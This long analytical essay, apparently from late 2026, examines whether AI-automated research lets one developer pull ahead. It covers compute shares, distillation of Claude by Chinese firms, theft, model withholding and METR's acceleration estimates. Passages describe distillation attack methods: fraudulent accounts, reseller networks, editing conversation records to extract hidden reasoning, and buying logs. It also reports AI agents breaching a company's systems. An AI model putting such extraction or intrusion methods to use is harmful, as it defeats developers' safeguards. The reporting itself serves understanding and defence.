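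The gap between countries is much wider. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. Adding the central estimate would raise China's share to about a tenth at most. China's chips, across all companies and uses, would then provide little more computing power than OpenAI alone used. Neither estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

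A compute bottleneck would therefore favour the United States over China much more clearly than it would favour any one American company over the others.

### Measuring the exponent

Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a laboratory gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and compute, then compares their progress. Because that would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of people. They also suggest surveying managers, at much lower cost, about how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

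The survey would probably not settle the matter. With equal weights, doubling the researchers makes progress 33% faster at *ρ* = −1 and 41% faster at *ρ* = 0, a difference few managers could detect. With a hundred times the researchers, progress would be twice as fast at −1, six times as fast at −0.2 and ten times as fast at 0. A company can't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could give some teams a hundred times as many AI agents as others while keeping every team's budget for experiments the same.

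A laboratory could use its own records to check whether small experiments are enough. For changes it adopted over several years, it could compare the benefit predicted by tests at a thousandth of full size with the actual benefit in the finished model. If the predictions stayed accurate as the models grew, Whitfill and Wu's estimate for raw compute would be the better guide. If the predictions became less accurate, or the tests had to grow with the models, their estimate for near-frontier experiments would be the better guide.

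Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers, or on what share of their research budgets this represents. OpenAI's 100-fold figure, for example, shows how fast the share of compute grew but not how large it was. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

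## How fast models and insights reach rivals

A rival has to pay for its own chips, but it can often get the leader's ideas and models much more cheaply. They spread through public products, distillation, published papers, staff who change jobs, shared suppliers and theft. Gan and Sytsma each represent this spread with a single number, and neither had measurements to base it on. The channels also differ in what a rival gets. It may learn only that something is possible, or it may get a recipe, a finished model, or skills that experienced researchers have trouble writing down.

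### What a public product reveals

Rivals learn that a capability is possible on the day the leader demonstrates it. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept its training method and full reasoning private. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar abilities. OpenAI says DeepSeek also copied its models' outputs, so DeepSeek may have had more to work from than the demonstration. Even without copying, every developer knew after o1's release that this line of research was worth devoting chips to.

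The wait can be shorter than that. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had outranked the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier weeks earlier. The ranking comes from Arena, a site where users vote on which of two answers they prefer, so it is a poor guide to how well a model does research.

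Rivals can also use the leader's product in their own research, which was the basis of Whitfill's objection. They can do this from the day of release, but they don't learn from it how the leader built the model.

### Distillation at industrial scale

Distillation gives a rival some of a finished model's skill without its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of the answers could serve directly as training examples. Distillers can also have the model they are copying write tens of thousands of practice tasks or grade their own model's answers. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to an answer it had already given.

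Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies distilling Claude went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

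OpenAI began complaining privately shortly after R1 came out in January 2025. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, it said DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). In June, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of the largest campaign it had yet seen to extract Claude's capabilities, with 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

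The figures that Anthropic published in September were larger still. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists them by company, and dividing by the number of days gives a rough daily rate:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
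| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

In two weeks of July, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Part of that increase may reflect better detection. Anthropic also competes with these companies and lobbies for restrictions on them, but other companies have accused them too. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) lists Google and xAI among the accusers, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a September complaint by OpenAI against Moonshot.

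The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further that month in a joint advisory. They named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. It argued that developers everywhere distil one another's models, including American ones, as quoted in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

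### How much distillation shortens the lag

Nobody appears to have measured how much distillation helps rivals. The agencies say it makes development "significantly shorter" but don't say by how many months, and EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not quantify its role in China's AI industry. A count of exchanges shows how hard a company tried to copy Claude, but not how much its model improved as a result.

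The closest thing to a measurement is a test by Anthropic. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, while one trained only on summaries of that reasoning solved 71.8%. So hiding the full reasoning makes distillation less effective, which is probably why, as Interconnects notes, Google stopped showing users the full reasoning of its Gemini models. But both models learned from Claude, so the scores do not show how well a developer would do without it.

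ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, may help show how much distilling rival models speeds up development. Its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling them and accepted slower progress as a result, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). If ByteDance's models took, say, three months longer than those of companies that distil, that would be an estimate of the time distillation saves, but a very rough one, because ByteDance has far more money than a start-up such as Moonshot.

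Distillation may also make a rival seem more advanced than it is. Microsoft (2026), which trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model without distillation, says that distilled ability is quicker to acquire but harder to steer, though it has an interest in saying so. Still, a rival that can imitate the leader's answers may not know how to produce the next improvement.

Distillation also does not remove the need for chips. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) warns that distillation could undercut American export controls, because Chinese developers can draw on American models' abilities. Anthropic argues that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, so the controls still slow it. Both could be right if copying needs fewer chips than inventing but still needs many.

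In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. The company stopped new accounts from editing Claude's record of a conversation, a method distillers had used to extract hidden reasoning. It also added classifiers that block extraction attempts, and resumed charging for some of the blocked requests.

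Cutting distillers' data by 90% may not make distillation 90% less useful, since the remaining examples may be the best ones. Distillers can also buy records of other people's conversations with Claude. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as harder to close. Anthropic warns that they can also switch to another company's model. The law offers limited help, because existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, as *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports.

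### Papers, people and suppliers

Rivals can learn a whole method from a paper on the day it is published. Frontier companies publish little about how they train their best models, while developers of open-weight models often publish a good deal. DeepSeek, for example, described R1's training in a paper. The leader can read these too, so it may learn more from its rivals' papers than they learn from its own. But papers tend to leave out failed attempts and the engineering tricks that make a method work at full scale.

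People carry that kind of knowledge with them when they change jobs. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* mentions reports that Meta offered signing bonuses of $100 million to researchers at rival companies. Bonuses that large suggest the researchers knew things they hadn't published, although Meta was presumably paying for talent too. California law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law restricts what new recruits may disclose, but they can tell their employer on the first day which ideas are worth trying, even if rebuilding a method with different code and colleagues may take months.

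Suppliers can spread both equipment and information among rival developers. Nvidia sells its chips to most of the leading developers, so improvements reach them all at about the same time. The start-up Mechanize is trying to build training data that would let AI take over software engineering. If it sold the same data to several developers, the data would give none of them an advantage over the others.

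Some companies that supply AI developers with computing power also compete with them. Anthropic rents chips from Google and has agreed a computing partnership with SpaceX, and both suppliers develop rival models. A supplier can see how many chips a customer uses, and may be able to guess when a large training run has begun. That is much less useful than knowing the training method, and there is little public evidence that methods leak through suppliers.

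### Theft of weights and secrets

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the finished model. In the earlier example, where leader and rival follow the same accelerating path four months apart, the rival stands at 116 points after eight months and the leader at 148. If the rival stole the leader's model that day, it would jump to 148 and erase the four-month lag. It could then stay level if it had as many chips and equally good research tools, but with fewer chips it would fall behind again, though from a much better starting point.

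Two security incidents in October 2026 show how close outsiders and employees can get to a company's secrets without obtaining a model. In one, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9 on accusations of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

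In the other incident, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026) reports Cathedral's claim that the agents took less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken Anthropic's rules for reporting security flaws, but Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

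Neither incident is known to have helped a rival. But an important insight is easier to steal than a model. Weights fill very large files that a company can keep on a few closely guarded machines, while the idea behind a better training method might fit in one message or come up in a meeting.

### How automation changes copying

If AI systems do most of the research, fewer employees may understand the key methods, so a rival that hires an employee may learn less. A company could also watch a small group more closely, though each member would know a larger share of the company's secrets. Anthropic already withholds details of how AI speeds up its research. It also redacted much of the evidence in a November 2026 assessment by METR, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

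However, AI researchers would leave a more complete written record than human teams, who keep some of what they know in their heads. AI agents work through code, instructions and logs, so anyone who copied those files might get a good part of the tacit skill along with the recipe. AI can also help break in and steal them, as Cathedral's agents showed.

Rivals could use their own AI to reconstruct a method from the results it produces. Suppose a new model makes it clear that a cheaper way of training exists, and a rival can think of 20 ways the leader might have done it. A human team that tests one a week may need 20 weeks to try them all, while AI agents that test ten a week would need two, provided the rival had enough chips for the experiments. PaperBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, measures a related skill, which is how well AI agents can reproduce published research. But those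 papers describe their methods, so reconstructing a secret method would be harder.

A simpler defence against both distillation and reconstruction is for the leader to delay release, because faster copying does not shorten the time before a rival has anything to copy. If the leader uses a model internally for one month and a rival then needs four months to match it, the lag is five months. If AI halves the rival's copying time, the lag falls to three months. But if the leader also starts keeping each model to itself for six months, the lag rises to eight.

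### Whether leaders will hold back their best models

Many AI researchers expect companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six gave more mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected such systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments, so the exact share is uncertain.

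The researchers gave these reasons:

| Reason | Favours | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid helping competitors | Keeping it internal | 12 |
| Save scarce compute for research | Keeping it internal | 10 |
| Stop the capability from spreading | Keeping it internal | 6 |
| Bring in revenue and investment | Release | 10 |
| Government may intervene | Release | 7 |
| Business model and culture | Release | 6 |
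| Customers can find valuable uses | Release | 4 |
| Secrets would leak anyway | Release | 3 |

The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and some participants came through personal recommendations. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The reasons people gave in the interviews are more useful than the exact percentages.

Several participants doubted that companies would have to choose between full release and complete secrecy. One expected companies to train a large model, keep it to themselves, and sell cheaper models distilled from it.

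Researchers interviewed for Transformer's 2025 article thought companies' best internal models were usually just one release ahead of what the public could use. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, said of a supposed better model, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." Davidson thought this could change once AI was responsible for most of a company's research progress.

### What withholding costs

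Refusing to serve distillers is fairly cheap. Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away requests that came to trillions of tokens, the small chunks of text in which developers measure and price AI output. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would bring in $10 million, and ten trillion only $100 million.

Withholding a model from everyone costs far more. A company with $40 billion in yearly revenue, whose new model would raise that by 20%, would lose $4 billion in sales by keeping the model internal for six months. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to show investors growing revenue to do it.

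The cost of holding back a model also depends on the competition. If a rival releases an equally good model, the company that held back may also lose some of its existing customers. With no close rival, it can keep selling its older model. A reader of Transformer's article similarly said that fierce competition discourages companies from hoarding their best models. A large lead could therefore reduce the cost of secrecy, and secrecy would help preserve the lead.

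A company that closes its products to the public loses revenue but gains computing power for research. One researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. A company that had split its compute evenly between research and customers could double its research compute by closing its products. But if its total compute was growing fourfold a year, as OpenAI's recently did, it would get the same doubling from six months of growth. That growth depends partly on revenue from customers.

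### Government review before release

The American government could also lengthen the time between building a model and releasing it. In 2026 it delayed or limited some public releases, although seven researchers in the interview study thought government intervention might prevent companies from keeping their best models to themselves.

An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis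 calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Government review need not delay a model's release if the developer gives the government access while running its own safety tests. If the review began only after those tests, it could delay release by up to a month. During a month-long delay, a developer that was allowed to use the model internally would gain a month of AI-assisted research before rivals could query the model. If AI research were moving four times as fast as before, that month would produce as much progress as four months did previously.

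The effect of a release delay on a lead depends on who has to wait. If every American company had to wait a month, their models would come out in the same order, but each company would have longer to use its newest model in private. Chinese developers that distil American models would start copying them a month later. An uneven delay could help an American rival, for example if the government held up one company's model while a competitor's went on sale.

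Outsiders cannot easily tell how long the reviews take in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that in early November the administration was still refusing to publish details of the arrangement.

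## How much AI had sped up research by late 2026, and at which developers

A delay in copying sets rivals back further if AI is already speeding up the leader's research. The most detailed evidence of whether it is comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data in 2026. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked there from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

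In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a gradable result, such as fixing a bug so that every test passes. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it is unclear how far such gains carry over to open-ended work.

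### From test scores to a pace of progress

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR plotted the scores of released and unreleased models over time and compared the slope before and after October 2025. It dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could start using it. It took these models' scores from Anthropic's records and did not ask to test the models itself.

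The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the error in each model's score, so the real uncertainty is larger. Other assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of test questions varies, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

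The result also depends on where the trend bends. Anthropic had the same problem in April with Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new line of models above its Opus line. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on that model's evaluation, progress looked 1.86 times as fast if the bend came at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it came at Opus 4.6.

A single large jump can also look like a faster trend. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted METR's published chart with a one-off jump at Mythos Preview and found that the trend was 1.63 times as steep after the jump as before it. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic moved at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice that pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could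 fit a jump with no lasting change, but thinks the unreleased ones rule that out.

When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR offers two possible explanations. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration came from scores becoming more accurate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the combined trend may understate its progress.

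### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and now try far more. A third preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

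These figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI sped up research. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the earlier pace. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives a speed-up of about 1.7. With METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3 in place of 2, the speed-up would be about 1.2 or 2.1.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why the effect on researchers' own work must be larger than the effect on overall AI progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. For overall progress to double, algorithms have to improve three times as fast if they normally account for half of progress and nothing else speeds up. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

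She then assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she thinks that after several months they might have to work about ten times as fast.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In an earlier METR trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. In a February progress report, METR (2026) said that newer models did seem to speed developers up but that its randomised trials had become unreliable. Cotra's figure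 doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate either, because she derives one from the other.

### What Anthropic kept out of the assessment

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

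In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the doubling refutes the strictest view of compute limits, because progress sped up with more labour even though compute growth had not. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute will slow research later. METR's report persuaded him that full automation is closer than he had thought, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress would then keep accelerating.

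Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of research progress, and forecasts for future models. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to keep confidential details from competitors who could use them to move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

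Anthropic's reason for the redactions suggests it believes its rivals don't yet know everything behind its acceleration and could use what they learned. If it's right, some of the speed-up comes from know-how that could spread, and Anthropic could lose its lead in methods. But a cautious company might redact the same details even if its rivals had already worked out most of them.

Readers also have to take METR's independence partly on trust. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

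### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's published estimates of how much AI had sped up its research were lower than METR's. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but did not think the evidence established it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

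In its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

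METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

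### Why more code is not equal progress

Anthropic also publishes figures on how much work Claude does. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) covers a securities filing in which the company said its daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate is more relevant to research speed than the amount of code, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

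Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR who was giving his own opinion, has tried to work out what such code figures imply. He started from an earlier one: in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, which gives coding and other work equal weight,

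researcher's output = √(code × other work)

Eight times as much code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

The result hardly changes if extra code is worth much less without more of the other work. Researchers would then spend less time coding, so AI would have to make them code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. They would still be about 2.7 times as productive, because the faster coding would free up time for other work.

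The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's earlier trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Cheap code also tempts people to make small changes that they wouldn't have bothered with before, and many of Anthropic's engineers work on products, not research. The table applies Kwa's formula to both of Anthropic's figures, first counting all the code and then assuming that two-thirds of it adds nothing:

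| Code per person, compared with before | Productivity if all the code counts | Productivity if a third of it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 45 times | 6.7 times | 3.9 times |

Anthropic calculated the two figures differently, so the change of method may explain part of the rise from 8 to 45. But METR's assessment contains no sign that the company's progress sped up anywhere near fivefold between the second quarter and the third. Lines of code seem to be becoming a worse measure of research as they become easier to produce.

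More productive researchers still have to wait for experiments. Kwa cites a rule of thumb that gives labour slightly more weight than compute. Under that rule, a 2.8-fold gain in productivity speeds up research by only about 1.8 times. He concludes that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled researchers' productivity at Anthropic, but one of his METR colleagues objected that wordier code and work of little value could together bring the productivity gain below twofold.

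### What OpenAI has measured

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably would not keep up with these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

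By October the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's November follow-up. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a success rate of 46% for delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate had been 23% in March.

Doubling the agents' success rate can more than double the time they save when someone has to check the results. If a researcher gives agents 100 three-hour tasks and spends half an hour checking each one, a 23% success rate saves only 19 of the original 300 hours, because checking takes 50 hours and redoing the failures takes 231. At 46%, the agents save 88 hours, and the work goes about 1.4 times as fast. The saving could be smaller for longer tasks. According to Kahn, people had to step in at least once in most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed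 successfully.

Success rates on delegated tasks also depend on what people choose to delegate. As agents improve, researchers may hand over harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Or they may learn which tasks agents are good at and stop handing over the rest, which would exaggerate it.

### Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers

There is much less evidence about other developers. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that proposes changes to a program, tests them and builds on the best ones. It made an important piece of the code that trains Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing power. These savings are small, and AlphaEvolve works only where a program can score each attempt. These results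 also predate the agents that Anthropic and OpenAI were using in 2026.

Chinese researchers have been automating research too. In 2025 a team including researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used a system called ASI-Arch to invent and test designs for language models. It ran 1,773 experiments and found 106 designs that the team considered state of the art, although the models were small. The Chinese developer MiniMax said in 2026 that an internal version of its M2.7 model had rewritten and tested the software around it for more than 100 rounds, improving performance by 30% on the company's own tests.

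The methods have reached China, but these examples don't show how much they have sped up Chinese developers' work. Chinese open-weight models can do much of the coding, and some developers had access to Claude through resellers. But Chinese developers have far fewer chips than the American laboratories, so they can run fewer agents and fewer of the experiments those agents propose.

### Whether one developer has sped up more than the others

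Anthropic's acceleration would lengthen its lead only if its rivals sped up less. In the earlier example, the rival is four months behind, and both developers gain 2 points a month until the leader doubles its pace. If the rival speeds up at the same moment, but not necessarily as much, they stand as follows a year later:

| Rival's pace, compared with before | Calendar lag after a year | Capability gap after a year |
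|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 months | 32 points |
| 1.4 times | 5.6 months | 22 points |
| 1.7 times | 3.8 months | 15 points |
| 2 times | 2 months | 8 points |

If the rival works at 1.7 times its old pace, the lag after a year is slightly shorter than at the start, but the leader is pulling away and the lag will eventually grow. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic alone ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times, which is far wider than the differences between these rows. So even if METR had studied OpenAI just as closely, its estimates might not have shown which company had sped up more.

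The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that Anthropic's progress may have accelerated simply because it started using large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The frontier had already sped up once, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. That acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled about a year later. nostalgebraist doubts that coding agents explain this second acceleration, since they were too weak to explain the first.

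If that is right, Anthropic sped up by catching up with a rival's method, and we can learn little about automated research from its acceleration. METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors mattered a lot in late 2025. But it also thinks AI has since become the main reason for the faster pace, based on evidence it could not publish. Both explanations could be true if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI assistance has kept it going. In that case, one would expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time, since its researchers also rely heavily on agents.

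Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be automating their research at about the same time, judging by what they have published. At each company, agents went from a modest aid to a large part of the research effort within 2026, and both companies sell coding agents that other developers can use. A large lead for either one is therefore less likely than Anthropic's figures alone would suggest. Their figures can't show which company gains more, because Anthropic reports the share of work that Claude leads, while OpenAI reports how often agents finish their assigned tasks.

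To compare developers properly, an outside evaluator would need the same data from each. The most useful data would be scores for every major model on one index, including unreleased models, and the date when most of the company's researchers could first use each one. Figures for growth in staff and compute over the same period would help separate their contribution from AI's. METR collected much of this at Anthropic. It also took part in a three-week exercise inside OpenAI in 2026, but that tested how well the company monitors its agents. METR's tests of public models can compare developers without such access, but they miss whatever a company hasn't released. These tests are also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the full title of their November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting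 harder to measure".

Each developer could also give its agents the same set of unpublished research problems, with the same budget for chips, and report how many they solved and how much human help they needed. To measure how much the agents speed up its own research, a developer could randomly assign comparable projects to teams using its newest model and teams using one from six months earlier. Researchers might accept this more readily than working without AI, and the difference between the teams would show how much a developer gains from six months' exclusive use of a better model.

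## Whether rivals fell further behind during 2025 and 2026

Until developers run comparisons like these, their models' public scores are the best evidence of whether any of them has pulled away. If a leader had been pulling away, the capability gap would have grown through 2026, the calendar lag would have started growing some months later, and one developer would have kept first place. If rivals had been keeping up, the lag would have held steady or shrunk, and first place would have kept changing hands. On the conditional view, the leading American laboratories would have stayed close to one another, while Chinese developers, with far fewer chips, would have fallen further behind.

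All of these effects would be small so far. METR's figures imply that AI had made Anthropic's research very roughly 1.7 times as fast by the autumn of 2026. In the earlier example, a leader with that speed-up gains 3.4 points a month instead of 2. If its rival never speeds up, the lag grows from 4 months to about 7 in a year, and the gap grows from 8 points to about 25. If the rival speeds up by the same amount four months later, the lag is still 4 months and the gap is about 14 points. A year in which only the leader sped up would therefore add about three months to the lag, and estimates of the lag can differ by almost that much depending on who calculates them and how.

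### Open-weight models on a general index

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best models by about three months on average since January 2023, with a gap of about 7 points on its index. Its figures for early 2026 were slightly larger, at four months and 8 points.

These figures are weak evidence that the lag grew. The October estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, and the May figure falls well inside its 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI also changed its method. In October it averaged the time open-weight models had taken to reach each level of the index, and in May it averaged the lag on each day.

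The treatment of ties matters more than either change. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark results at random and recalculates the index. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leading model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6, which is above GPT-5, from August 2025, but below Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on November 18, 2025, and scored 153.5. Counted strictly, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. If it counts as tied with Gemini 3 Pro and the slightly stronger models OpenAI released in December, it was two and a half months behind.

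Ties shorten the lag but not the gap, so the two published averages, a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, are inconsistent. Together they would mean that the frontier was gaining 24 points a year. Under the strict rule the lag is six months, which gives 16 points a year, much closer to the 14 that Epoch AI has measured directly.

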